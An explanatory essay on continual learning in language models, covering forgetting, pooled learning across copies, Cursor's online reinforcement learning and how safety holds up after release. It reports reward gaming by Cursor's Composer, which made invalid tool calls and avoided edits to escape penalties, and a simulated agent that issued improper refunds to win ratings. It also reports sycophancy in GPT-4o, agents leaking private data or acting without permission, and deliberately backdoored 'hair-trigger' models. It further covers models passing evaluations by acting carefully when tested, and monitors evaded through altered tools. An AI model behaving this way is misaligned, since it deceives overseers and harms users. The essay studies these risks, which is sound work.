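The Infinite Faculty essay argues that researchers spent too long on forgetting. It points out that developers already train language models in very different stages, from internet text to conversations to problems with checkable answers, and that this would fail if each stage destroyed what the model learned in the last. Researchers have also found that skills that seem lost often remain inside a network, and that retraining only its final layers can bring them back. The evidence from the 20 invented facts fits this.

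The author gives much of the credit to size and pretraining. In the example of the two firms, the harm to Hartley's prediction came from one product:

change in the Hartley prediction ≈ −η (∇f · g)

The vector ∇f lists how strongly each weight affects the Hartley prediction, and is (1, 0) for w and b. The vector g lists how the Moss error changes with each weight, and is (−2, −2). With a step size η of 0.5, the Hartley prediction changes by −η∇f·g = +1, from two weeks to three. In a space with many dimensions, two unrelated directions are usually almost perpendicular, so their dot product is close to zero. A network with more weights can therefore learn one thing with less risk of disturbing another.

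But Fallah and colleagues cite a study in which larger language models forgot more during fine-tuning. The answer probably depends on how researchers train and compare the models. Developers also run their training stages on enormous, carefully mixed collections of data, and training a model on twenty facts in a row, or on one firm's invoices, is a harsher test of whether it keeps its earlier skills.

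Avoiding interference has a limit, because when two directions are perpendicular and this product is zero, learning one thing neither harms nor helps the other. The author thinks this missing help is the real weakness of language models. A mathematician who has learned hundreds of concepts learns the next one faster, and may understand earlier ones better because of it. Models have trained on far more material than any mathematician, but they learn a new field less efficiently and reliably than that training would lead us to expect. This is close to Sutskever's complaint about generalization and Byrnes's about accumulation. The author adds that a model may reach new results in a field without learning it as efficiently as a person would.

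Stephanie Chan, a researcher on in-context learning, has suggested in *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting* that a model can change its weights more precisely if it can work out from its context which task it faces. In the example, z indicates whether an invoice comes from Hartley or Moss. Without z, the network would have to use w for both firms and could only compromise between them. In-context learning could supply something like z when nobody has labelled the tasks. The abstract of Chan's talk on tests of this idea does not give the size of the effect.

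Russin and colleagues found that a network that solves a task in context stores little in its weights. Context may therefore protect old skills partly by preventing new learning in the weights.

### Whether the pieces already exist

In discussions of AI, an overhang is unused capacity that one missing piece could release quickly. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that continual learning is such a piece. Models already hold more knowledge in their weights than anyone could learn in several lifetimes, and they can keep a 300-page book in context, but nothing connects the weights and the context. Its author expects something like Titans or Hope to connect them fairly soon, and thinks this could speed up progress as reinforcement learning did in late 2024. Progress could even jump if sessions contain a great deal worth keeping, contrary to Pope's claim that AI development wastes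 little learning.

The post also gives reasons to expect a slow start. In early 2026 the largest published Titans and Hope models had about 0.8 and 1.3 billion weights, and had trained on very little data by commercial standards. Companies save money by running many users' requests together on one set of weights, which would be much harder if each user had separate weights. The author therefore expects the first uses to be updates that many users share, or custom models for firms willing to pay. A firm that pays an engineer over $200,000 a year might also pay for a model whose weights hold the firm's code, documents and habits.

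A reader of the post thought the main obstacle was data. Books and web pages rarely show someone failing, getting feedback and improving, so models have seen few examples of how people learn. Training on such records might be enough to make a Titans-like system learn continually, but companies would first have to collect them. The results from 2026 support a cautious version of the overhang argument. Several groups moved information from context into weights, but each method lost part of it, damaged something else or had passed only a short test. If these losses shrink gradually, the gains should also arrive gradually. Either way, developers would need to rethink the safety tests they run on frozen weights.

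### The forecast for 2026

Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that in 2026 "continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way," according to Transformer. A reasonable standard would be a widely used model that learns new skills over months of work, stores them in its weights, and can still do what it could before. By the end of November 2026, none of the methods above had met that standard. Their tests covered 20 facts, a few tasks or 100 scenarios, usually on models with four to eight billion weights. The largest, *Internalizer*, had stored single documents.

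The forecast looks better by a looser standard that counts notes and long contexts as learning. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI argued in Transformer that developers need only keep scaling up their systems to get something indistinguishable from human learning. October's mathematical results show how much a model can do with little or no lasting learning, but not that it learns on the job.

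CNA's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model from November to January to improve its security. Anthropic was therefore still planning another large, separate round of training. This does little to show whether it has a good method of continual learning, since a larger model would need its own training anyway, and companies may not publish their best methods.

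Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that Google's Hope was not a breakthrough and probably just made a model forget a little less. He said human-level learning would require a system to collect its own training data from new experiences, work out what problem it was trying to solve, and add what it learned without overwriting old memories. The 2026 experiments mostly tested the last of these. The researchers chose the tasks and supplied a way to check the answers, and in most of the tests they also decided when to switch training from one task to the next.

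## Whether good behaviour and safety tests survive learning after release

Most experiments on changing weights measured whether a model kept its skills. A developer also needs to know whether it still refuses dangerous requests, tells the truth and protects its users' privacy. Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI's capabilities to generalise further than its good behaviour. Learning after release could widen that gap, because a model at work gets constant feedback on whether it finished the job and much less on how it behaved. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that a model's refusals depend on the same weights as everything else it does, so a model that can forget old skills can also forget its safety training.

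### Three routes to changed goals

A model's goals could change after release through its work, reflection or shared memory, according to the 2026 series of posts that rates agents by how well they keep learning.

A model that keeps learning on the job can be rewarded for bad habits. Before release, its developer can remove training tasks that reward cheating, but afterwards customers choose the tasks, and they don't select them for their effect on the model's character. Similarly, someone who bills by the hour may become less honest about time, and salespeople often get better at manipulating others. The effects on a model can also spread beyond the task. Jan Betley and colleagues found that models trained to write insecure code began to misbehave in unrelated conversations.

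In an example from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, some users who object when CodeBot, an imaginary coding assistant, refuses a request are security professionals with good reasons for asking. Suppose this is true of 98 in every 100 who object. Giving in would please all 100, including the two who mean harm, so training on user satisfaction would wear away CodeBot's refusals even though nobody had set out to attack it.

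Reflection could also lead an agent to treat its old values as special cases of a simpler and broader one. The researcher Richard Ngo calls this process value systematization. A person might start from ordinary morality, decide that preventing suffering explains most of it, and become a utilitarian. This can lead them to care about animals or, in the extreme, to favour killing everyone to end suffering. An accounting agent might be told to chase late payments, protect clients' privacy and obey the law. If it concluded that all three instructions exist to protect the firm, it might ignore privacy whenever the firm stood to gain.

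Several researchers doubt that agents would question their goals, since an agent can work out how to reach a goal without asking whether it is worthwhile. The series argues in response that long tasks involve many subgoals, and that an agent has to judge whether each is worth pursuing. It is less clear that the agent would also question its main instructions. Continual learning matters here because an agent that saves its conclusions will act on them the next day.

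Shared memory could then spread a change from one copy of a model to others. Alex Mallen, who writes on AI safety, argues that some values would spread more readily than others. An AI that wants long-term influence, unlike one that doesn't, has a reason to give later copies the same aim. A weak form of this already exists. Adele Lopez has documented chatbot personas that persuade users to post prompts online that bring out the same persona in other people's conversations.

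How serious these risks are depends on the kind of update. The series distinguishes updates in three ways, all of them matters of degree:

| | Easier to oversee | Harder to oversee |
|---|---|---|
| How far updates can take a model from the version its developer tested | Bounded, such as a short file of notes | Unbounded, such as weights that change every day for years |
| Whether people can read the updates | Legible, such as notes in plain language | Opaque, such as most changes to weights |
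| Who receives the updates | Individual, such as one firm's copy | Shared by many copies |

Shared updates have the advantage of leaving the developer fewer versions to test. Text is riskier than weights in one respect, because an agent could copy its files and start new agents like itself without stealing any weights. The series predicts that companies will keep models with unbounded, opaque updates mostly inside their own laboratories and sell tested snapshots of them. That could change if competitors released such models openly and the models proved much more capable.

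### One harmless training step

A model can pass every test and still contain bad behaviour that a little more training would bring out. In *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) proved that such models can exist and then built some.

The proof relies on the fact that different weights can compute exactly the same thing. Take two tiny models that each multiply an input by two weights:

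output = w₂ × w₁ × x

In the balanced model, both weights are 1. In the lopsided model, w₁ is 10 and w₂ is 0.1. Both models return whatever number they receive, so they give identical answers on every test. Each model then takes one training step on a single example, with input 1 and correct answer 2. Gradient descent on half the squared error changes each weight in proportion to the size of the other. With a step size of 0.1, both weights of the balanced model rise to 1.1, and its answer becomes 1.21. In the lopsided model, w₁ rises to 10.01 and w₂ to 1.1, and its answer becomes about 11.

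Someone could choose a hidden arrangement of a large network's weights so that the network gives a particular forbidden answer after one ordinary training step. Bakman and colleagues proved that the number of forbidden answers that can be hidden in a network this way grows with its number of spare weights.

They then trained two small language models, Llama 3.2 and Mistral, to minimise

loss = error on good answers now + error on bad answers after one harmless training step

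The table shows how the altered Llama behaved before and after a single training step on different data. The harmless step used 32 everyday instructions and answers from Alpaca, a public dataset.

| | Safe responses to harmful requests | Correct trivia answers | Score for recalling private facts it should have forgotten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 95.4% | 54.9% | 0 |
| After a step on the same 32 examples | 8.5% | 6.2% | 1 |
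| After a step on a different set of everyday instructions | 22.3% | 52.6% | 1 |
| After a step on maths problems | 92.3% | 54.9% | 0 |

Normal versions of both models barely changed after the same step. The researchers deliberately built the fragile versions and do not claim that ordinary training commonly produces them. The result shows that tests of a model's answers cannot guarantee its behaviour after an update, but it does not show how often such a model would occur by accident. It matters most to a firm that takes a model from a source it does not trust and then lets it learn. An evaluator could train a copy for one step and test it again, but an evaluator who used maths problems would have passed the fragile Llama.

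Less extreme damage is easier to cause by accident. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) cites earlier findings that fine-tuning on as few as ten hostile examples can break a model's safety training, and that ordinary instruction datasets, including Alpaca, can weaken it. These findings come from full fine-tuning, which is closer than a single step to what a model would undergo if it learned from its work every day.

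### Agents that learn from their own work

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested systems that improve themselves. In one method, a model sets itself coding problems and trains on its attempts to solve them. All the models trained this way became less safe. In two small models followed through 200 training steps, the share of safe responses to harmful requests drifted down, even though the problems contained nothing explicitly harmful.

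Notes alone can have a similar effect. Qwen3-Coder, a Chinese model with 480 billion weights, went through a set of real software problems three times and summarised the strategies that had worked, while its weights stayed frozen. Its refusal rate on requests to write harmful code fell from 99.4% to 54.4% when its notes were in the context. Telling the model to treat the notes as reference material and make its own decision raised the refusal rate to 66.9%.

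The change can also come suddenly. In a simulation of 100 rounds of customer service, another agent's safety stayed stable for 50 rounds. The agent then received a high rating after refunding a customer who had no good claim to a refund. It began to treat refunds as a way to earn high ratings, and by round 60 its safety had collapsed. This was one simulated run, but it is a clear case of a bad habit being rewarded during work, without any training step.

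*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) measured both skill and safety in agents given the email, calendar, health records and finances of a fictional person. Some agents could revise their own instructions, memory rules or tools after each task, while their weights stayed frozen. On later tasks, the agents that had learned succeeded 47.2% of the time, compared with 35.7% for otherwise identical agents that had not. The agents that had learned also behaved unsafely in 316 of 720 tests, for example by revealing private details or acting without permission, while the other agents did so in none.

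The zero makes the difference look larger than it is, because the researchers searched for tasks on which the learning agent would fail and the other would not. Across all the task versions they tried, the learning agents behaved unsafely in 32% of attempts and the others in 24%. Even these figures cannot show how often an ordinary user would meet the problem, because the search was designed to find failures.

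Most of the failures came from applying a useful rule too widely. An agent that had combined records from several sources for one task might also combine them when the result was going to someone who should not see them. Tools caused the most trouble; for example, one agent wrote a tool that removed private details only when asked, when it should have removed them by default.

Groups of agents may also become less cautious as they talk to each other. *The Devil Behind Moltbook* (2026) describes agents that talked at length without outside feedback. As the conversation grew, some agreed to a dangerous plan, reasoning that it was an academic exercise, and added details to it. The paper attributes this to recent text gradually outweighing the safety training in the weights. Its examples are selected logs, so they don't show how common the behaviour is.

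The evidence partly supports the view that capabilities would outpace alignment. In *SEABench*, skill rose while safety fell, as Yudkowsky and Soares would predict, but the agents mostly went wrong by stretching a rule too far or refusing less often. None of these studies reports an agent that developed a new long-term goal, so the routes through reflection and shared values remain largely theoretical. Byrnes's sharp left turn would also need open-ended learning, which none of these agents had.

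### How user feedback changed GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

OpenAI trains its models on a combination of reward signals for qualities such as correctness, safety and helpfulness. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. User feedback can favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the new signal, along with other changes, weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

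The checks before release did not prevent it. Standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the good test results and user feedback, and finished releasing the update on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and on Monday the company began restoring the previous version for everyone, which took about a day.

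This was an ordinary one-step update, not continual learning. But a model that learned directly from its users would receive much the same feedback, without a review before each change. The repair also depended on having one earlier version that everyone could go back to. If each user's copy had learned separately, the developer would have had to decide how far to roll back each one, and users would have lost anything useful their copies had learned after that point.

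### Why a test result expires

If a model's weights keep changing after release, its safety test results gradually become out of date. The company Cursor already updates the model behind its code-completion tool several times a day, according to *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025).

Testing every new version would be very expensive. In *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, Chan imagines each Fortune 500 company with its own model, updated every minute, which would produce 720,000 new versions a day. Repeated testing can also make the tests less reliable. A model that learns from everything it does may learn to pass them, or to behave more carefully when asked the formal, systematic questions that evaluators tend to ask.

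Pacchiardi and colleagues propose that evaluators study the whole path a system takes as it learns. After each exchange, the system's internal state changes:

new state = U(old state, input, output, feedback)

U is the system's rule for updating itself. Evaluators can't easily interpret the system's state, so they would measure its behavioural profile, meaning what it can do and what it tends to do. Current tests measure this profile at release. Pacchiardi and colleagues want to know which profiles the system could reach later, how likely each one is, and which profile a particular copy is moving towards.

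Their method starts with a sandbox in which simulated users work with many copies of the system over many sessions. Copies of an accounting agent, for example, might spend a simulated year at different firms, some honest and some pressing the agent to hide income. The evaluators would periodically pause the learning and run their usual tests. They could then train a second program on the results to forecast how a real copy's behaviour will change, and to warn when those changes become hard to predict.

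Such forecasts could fail if small differences grow quickly, as they do in the weather. The gap between two nearly identical copies might grow roughly as

gap after n sessions ≈ initial gap × e^(λn)

where λ sets the speed of growth. If the gap doubled every session, it would be about a million times larger after 20 sessions. Copies might also settle into a few different stable patterns of behaviour. In that case, a sandbox in which every copy turned out well would not rule out a rare series of events that led somewhere worse. The customer service agent shows the difficulty. A trial that stopped after 50 rounds would have found nothing wrong.

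Nobody knows how often real systems behave like this, and Pacchiardi and colleagues offer a plan but no results. They recommend trying the plan first on today's agents, which learn through context and notes. They also want developers to favour learning rules that make small differences shrink, limit how much a copy can learn before someone checks it, and pause or undo learning when the forecasts stop working.

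The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests a simpler rule: repeat the tests whenever a model drifts too far from the version that passed them. But drift is hard to measure. One small step was enough to transform the fragile Llama, and Qwen3-Coder lost almost half of its refusals with no change to its weights. A limit on weight changes would have missed the second case and perhaps the first. The initiative also hopes that researchers will learn to check after each update whether the parts of a network that produce refusals are still intact, but no one yet has tools reliable and efficient enough to do this continuously.

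Chan suggests looking for properties that should hold no matter how much a model learns. For example, a self-driving car should obey traffic laws the same way day and night, even if the laws change. Evaluators could test that consistency without working out the right answer to every new situation.

### What the law says about later learning

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines AI systems to include those that adapt after deployment. Its duties concerning this adaptation apply to high-risk systems, such as those that help employers choose staff or lenders judge whether a borrower will repay.

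Article 15 requires developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after sale to remove or reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. For example, a recruitment system might rank applicants and then learn from which ones managers hire. Managers tend to choose from the top of the list, so the system would partly be learning from its own earlier rankings.

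Under Article 43 of the EU AI Act, a high-risk system must undergo a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements, and must undergo a new one after any substantial modification. If the system continues to learn, changes do not require a new assessment if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documents for the original one. The provider must also monitor the system's performance after sale.

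This rule makes sense for narrow learning, such as a credit model that adjusts a few numbers within fixed limits. It fits a general-purpose model much less well, because the provider would have to say beforehand how the system will change, and Pacchiardi and colleagues doubt that anyone can yet forecast that reliably. The rules refer to systems rather than weights, so they could plausibly apply to an agent that learns only through notes. Whether or not they do, an ordinary bookkeeping assistant would probably not count as high-risk.

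The Act sets separate duties for general-purpose models, and the strictest apply to models that pose what it calls systemic risk. It presumes such risk when training a model took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53 also uses a threshold based on computing power. Wilf-Townsend, a law professor at Georgetown University, points out that such thresholds would become a poorer guide to what a model can do if the model gained new abilities in use. A drug company might gradually and unintentionally add to a model's knowledge of dangerous biology, long after the model had passed a safety audit.

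Learning after release would also make it harder to decide who is responsible for harm. In Wilf-Townsend's example, a developer trains a model not to discriminate by race, an insurance software company adapts it, and an insurance agent's everyday use gradually teaches it to discriminate again. The agent caused the change but could not easily have noticed it, and the developer, who has the expertise, no longer controls the model. Wilf-Townsend expects this to increase pressure for continuous monitoring, which could threaten users' privacy, or for rules about what developers let their models learn.

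### Updating good behaviour along with skill

Learning after release could also improve a model's behaviour. If an agent handled a new situation badly, its developer could immediately train it on that case instead of adding another instruction and hoping the agent followed it. The 2026 series suggests that a developer could give a model a little character training each day before returning it to use.

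Chan argues that keeping a model's values stable is closely related to preventing catastrophic forgetting, and that solving continual learning "in the right ways" could avoid these problems. She compares the aim to the philosopher W. V. Quine's picture of human belief as a web. Experience easily changes beliefs at the edge, while logic and, in Chan's version, basic values sit near the centre and rarely change. For example, a bookkeeper who learns a new program does not normally become more willing to falsify accounts. Chan asks whether existing methods, such as replay or penalties on changes to important weights, could protect such a core in a neural network.

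Results so far are modest. Shao and colleagues gave extra safety training to one of the models that had trained itself on coding problems. Its share of safe responses rose from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its level before the self-training. How a developer trains a model before release may matter more. In *SEABench*, agents built on Kimi K2.5 behaved unsafely in 60.8% of the final tests, and those built on GPT-5.6 Luna in 30.0%. The researchers searched for failures separately for each model, so the comparison is rough.

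People can read an agent's notes to see what it chooses to save, which is a clue to what it treats as important. Its reasoning can also provide clues. Das and colleagues built a monitor that read the Kimi agents' reasoning, and it caught 56 of 79 harmful responses and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90% of the harmful responses from agents that had changed their instructions or memory rules, but only 55% from those that had changed their tools. When agents had changed their tools, the reasoning often looked harmless and the fault was inside the tool.

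Notes can also become less accurate as an agent keeps rewriting them. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how repeated summaries can change the strength of a recorded preference, so that "the owner prefers paper invoices" might become "the owner insists on paper invoices". Accurate notes can cause trouble too. The customer service agent could truthfully record that a customer received a refund and then gave a high rating, and someone checking its notes for bad intent would find nothing to delete.

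## What would still separate a continually learning model from a person

Suppose researchers solved the problems of forgetting and of keeping a model's behaviour stable, and a developer released an LLM that kept learning in its weights. Most of Patel's complaint would no longer apply. A model working beside the bookkeeper would handle the accounting program better in June than in March, because practice had changed its weights. The table lists the remaining differences between the model and her.

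| | Person | Frozen model with notes | Continually updated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where new ability goes | Synapses | The context window and saved files | The weights, with files for details |
| How soon it appears | Facts within minutes, lasting skill over days to years | As soon as the text is in the context | In the weights after the next update, which takes hours at best |
| Who selects the experience | Largely the person, within limits that schools and employers set | Users set the tasks, and the model chooses what to note down | Users set the tasks, and the developer chooses what to train on |
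| Whether copies share it | People have no copies and must teach each other | Yes, if they can open the same files | Yes, if they run on the same weights |
| Whether someone can undo it | Not on purpose, though skills fade | Yes, by editing the notes | Yes, by restoring earlier weights, which also removes everything learned since |
| What supplies the reward | Drives such as hunger and curiosity, as well as praise and pay | Nothing rewards the weights, though ratings can shape the notes | A signal that the developer defines |

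Developers can restore a model's earlier weights, so unlike an employer with a worker, they can train a duplicate on unfamiliar work, test it, and delete it if it has picked up a bad habit. But the ability to share learning between copies is probably the most important difference for what such a model could do.

### One set of weights in many jobs

Geoffrey Hinton uses the term "mortal computation" for learning that is tied to one piece of hardware. *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (2024) explains that the learned values work only in that device, so the knowledge dies with it. Digital weights run equally well on any suitable machine, so their knowledge survives. The brain's computation is mortal, and people can pass on what they know only by getting others to imitate them. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence*, Hinton (2023) calls this "a slow and painful process"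 and contrasts it with thousands of identical digital agents that study different data and share what they learn by averaging.

Averaging works because all the copies start from the same weights w. Each copy works out how its own day's errors should change those weights, and the developer combines the results:

Δw = −(η/N) Σ ∇Eₖ(w)

N is the number of copies, Eₖ is the error of copy k on its own work, and η is the step size. A single copy that had done all the work would make exactly the same change. The match is less exact if the copies take many steps before anyone combines them, because their weights drift apart. Averaging the synapses of two people would be meaningless, since a synapse in one brain has no exact counterpart in another.

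This sharing could produce the combined learning that Patel expected from copies in different jobs. In a Dwarkesh Podcast essay of December 2025, he described a more detailed version, which he credited to the AI researcher Beren Millidge. Agents that keep learning would do different jobs, then bring what they learned back to a "hive mind" model, which would distil it in batches. Each agent could have a common core of problem-solving ability plus the knowledge its own job requires.

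A continually learning model would gather far more experience than a person can in a lifetime. A career of 40 years at 250 working days a year comes to 10,000 days, so 10,000 copies working at human speed would gather a career's worth of experience every day. Dwarkesh Podcast's *What fully automated firms will look like* describes a hypothetical Google with a million AI software engineers, who would gather 100 careers' worth a day at the same rate.

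The model's experience would also be more varied than a person's. Suppose one copy does a firm's accounts and sees that a supplier's invoices arrive late every autumn, while another copy plans shipping elsewhere and learns that a certain port backs up at that time of year. Two people with this knowledge would have to meet and talk before either could explain the delay. A model with pooled weights might recall both facts in response to one question. A person may master two or three occupations, but 1,000 occupations make 499,500 pairs, and for many of those pairs nobody has ever been expert in both.

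Pretraining already pools what people have written about almost every field. Pooled learning on the job would add what nobody writes down, such as how a particular kind of client reacts to a late bill. Patel argues that this would speed up the process by which human cultures build on earlier ideas. He cites the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who links a society's inventiveness to how freely information moves between minds, and points to historical evidence that larger populations produce more ideas. Patel presents all this as speculation and says he is 25% sure that it roughly describes how firms of AGIs would work.

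### What might keep the skills apart

Putting two skills into one network does not ensure that it will combine them. Gemini combined invented facts less well after fine-tuning on them than when it had them in its context. A pooled model might therefore have learned about the port and the invoices and still not connect them, unless its training rewarded such connections or something in the context prompted the model to make them.

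The weights may also run out of room. Cursor, which makes a popular code editor, built its own model, Composer, for programming alone. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, two people who worked on it explain that a model's weights have a finite capacity, and that devoting all of it to one task makes the model both better at that task and cheaper to run. Patel thinks facts take little room, since a version of Llama with seven billion weights already contains more about both particle physics and leaking drains than any non-expert knows. Complex skills seem to him to take a lot, so he expects working copies to share most facts and specialise in skills. In that case only the large central model could combine skills widely, and it would cost the most to use.

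Plain averaging also dilutes rare lessons. If one copy in 10,000 learns how a certain laboratory prepares its slides, that lesson gets one ten-thousandth of the weight in the average. Some lessons would also interfere with each other, as those about Hartley and Moss did. Patel suggests that a central model could absorb knowledge better through written summaries or precise edits to its weights. Researchers have not yet shown that a long series of such edits works reliably.

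Firms may refuse to pool their copies' experience. Patel argues that when skilled labour becomes easy to copy, a company's main advantage will be the knowledge and data specific to its industry. That would give it a strong reason to keep its copy's experience out of weights its competitors also use. Pooling would be easiest within one very large company, or in work where customers don't mind sharing.

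Another limit is that copies of one model begin with the same knowledge and habits, so they may overlook the same things. A million people have each learned from a different small part of the world, and Patel's argument from population size depends on more copies bringing more ideas in the same way. The copies could grow apart as they did different jobs, but each merger would make them more alike again and could spread one copy's changed values to the rest.

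### Products that learn from their users

Cursor already runs a modest version of this cycle. Its Tab model tries to predict a programmer's next edit after every keystroke or cursor movement. If the model is confident enough, the editor shows the prediction, and the programmer can accept it by pressing Tab. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) reports over 400 million requests a day and explains how Cursor trains the model on which suggestions users accept and reject.

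Suppose that the company wants to show a suggestion only if the user has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. It can give a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 when the model suggests nothing. If p is the chance of acceptance, then

expected reward for a suggestion = 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion with a 40% chance earns 0.15 on average, while one with a 10% chance loses 0.15, so the model does best by staying silent in the second case. The reward that Cursor really uses also takes account of the size of the suggestion and whether it leads to further ones. Training then changes the weights in the direction

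average of [ reward × ∇ log p(suggestion | code; θ) ]

which makes rewarded suggestions more likely and penalised ones less so. The formula is valid only for suggestions that came from the current weights. After each update, Cursor therefore has to release the new version and collect fresh responses, and in September 2025 one such round took 1.5 to 2 hours. Jain mentions no test of each version before its release.

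The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative changes, then 0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01, so users accepted about as many suggestions as before. The model had mostly learned when not to make a suggestion. That helps someone trying to concentrate, but it is much narrower than the learning Patel's editors show.

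In March 2026 Cursor described a similar method for Composer, which carries out longer programming tasks by reading files, editing them and running commands. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company can release an improved version as often as every five hours. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens of users' interactions with the current version, turns the users' responses into rewards and adjusts all the weights. It then runs a set of tests on the new version and releases it if it has not become significantly worse. One of these tests, CursorBench, consists of real requests from Cursor's own engineers and researchers, paired with solutions that people selected by hand. Jackson and colleagues don't say whether any of the tests cover safety.

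In a trial with users of Composer 1.5, the share of the model's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. These gains are small compared with those from ordinary training. Composer 2 and its successor, Composer 2.5, both started from Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*.

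Composer also learned to exploit its reward. It calls tools to read files or run commands, and Cursor at first discarded any example with an invalid call. To avoid a negative reward, Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits, because it was not penalized for code it had not written. Without a correction, it would have edited less and less. Cursor began to count invalid calls as failures. Cursor noticed the second problem while monitoring how often the model edited code, and changed the reward for edits.

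Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make cheating easier to catch. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, but a programmer who needs working code will complain. This argument is convincing for failures that annoy users, but complaints give little protection against behaviour that users like, such as the flattery that OpenAI's feedback signal encouraged in GPT-4o.

The system also learns much less from each event than a person does. Jackson and colleagues say the training signal is noisy and requires large batches of data to make progress. Averaging N independent signals reduces random error by a factor of √N, so 10,000 responses give an estimate 100 times as precise as one. Cursor has that many, but the bookkeeper may need only one correction from her manager. The need for many responses could limit Cursor's plan to tailor Composer to particular organisations, since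 one firm's programmers supply far fewer than all of Cursor's users. Feedback may improve as Composer takes on longer tasks, because users will judge finished results instead of single edits, but they will do so less often.

Cursor is unusual in updating this quickly. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper on rewards for coding agents, describes the use of feedback in such agents as still largely passive and offline. Developers extract feedback from old records and use it in a later round of training.

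### Who directs the learning

Composer's users choose its tasks, and Cursor's staff choose and repair its reward. In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) see this reliance on engineers as a basic difference between AI systems and animals. They say that models learn "essentially nothing" after deployment, which is too strong if it includes learning in context. But their main point would apply even if the weights changed every hour, because the people running the training would still make the decisions that a child makes for herself.

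Dupoux and colleagues give the example of a toddler with a new toy. She may try things at random, copy another child, follow an adult's instructions, or pause and imagine what the toy could do, and she switches between these by herself. Infants also pay most attention to sequences that are neither too simple nor too complicated, so in effect they choose material at the right level for learning. Older children ask for help when they realise that they don't understand. The researchers conclude that current AI lacks three abilities that animals have: choosing what to learn from, switching between ways of learning, and sensing how well they are doing.

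They propose a design with three parts. System A learns by observing, as a language model does when it learns to predict text. System B learns by acting and seeing what happens, as in reinforcement learning. System M directs the other two. It monitors signals such as surprise and uncertainty, and decides when to explore, when to practise and when to replay old experience. In simplified form:

A₀, B₀, M = Init(φ)

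Aᵢ₊₁, Bᵢ₊₁ = Update(M, Aᵢ, Bᵢ, environment)

φ corresponds to the genome. It sets the starting state of A and B, which change with experience, and fixes M for life. An outer search, corresponding to evolution, looks for the φ that produces the best learners. Dupoux and colleagues, like Byrnes, treat a lifetime as the counterpart of training, but they want developers to run the evolutionary stage too. This would take an enormous amount of computation, because the outer search might need millions of results and gets only one from each simulated life. They think fully autonomous learning is probably decades away.

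The paper proposes a design but reports no experiments, and the estimate of decades assumes that developers will need something like this outer search. They might find an easier way. Patel has imagined a model that takes general feedback, such as "this clip is dull", and invents its own practice problems with checkable answers, though in 2025 he thought it would be very hard to build. People also depend on others more than the toddler example suggests. The bookkeeper's employer chose the new program, and she learned how to study at school. Dupoux and colleagues accept that people acquire learning strategies through their culture, and argue that a fixed System M could still allow this.

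Even so, solving continual learning in the narrow sense would let a model store lessons but not decide which ones to seek. After a month with the new program, the bookkeeper may notice that she doesn't understand how it handles foreign currencies and spend an afternoon finding out. A model that trained only on the tasks customers brought would practice with foreign currencies only if customers asked about them.

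A self-directed model would be harder to supervise. Dupoux and colleagues warn that the more freedom a system has to explore, the harder it is to guarantee that it keeps to its intended goals, and they suggest that people may need to inspect or restrict System M. They compare this risk with evolution, which gave animals motives such as play and exploration that can lead to addiction or self-harm when conditions change. An artificial agent with its own rewards could go wrong in a similar way. Cursor could correct Composer's tricks because its staff had written the reward formula, but they would find it harder to correct curiosity that had developed over millions of simulated lives.

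### Which inferences from people would hold

If a model's weights kept changing after release, human careers would become good evidence about what it could come to do. An interviewer can learn little about what a recruit will be able to do in five years, because practice produces skills that the recruit doesn't yet show. Evaluators would have to assume the same about tests run before a model's release. Byrnes's story of Ev would also apply more directly, because the model would keep learning after its developers had finished testing it.

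Human history would still be a poor guide to how fast a continually learning model would improve. People need years to become experts, and civilisation took thousands of years to develop, partly because so little of what one person learns reaches anyone else. Pooled weights might keep much more of what is learned than the one ten-thousandth that Pope guessed for culture, so models could improve faster than human history suggests wherever reliable feedback is plentiful. That would also weaken Pope's reason for expecting no sudden jump, since he attributes the human jump to losing less of what each generation learned. Where feedback is scarce, a model that needs thousands of examples could learn more slowly than a person who needs one.

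Continual learning would not automatically give a model the breadth of human invention either. People entered new fields because some of them pursued questions that nobody had set. A model trained on customers' approval would get better at the work customers already wanted, and might never learn to ask what a mathematician would ask next. The case for expecting human breadth would be much stronger for a model that also chose its own problems and judged its own progress.

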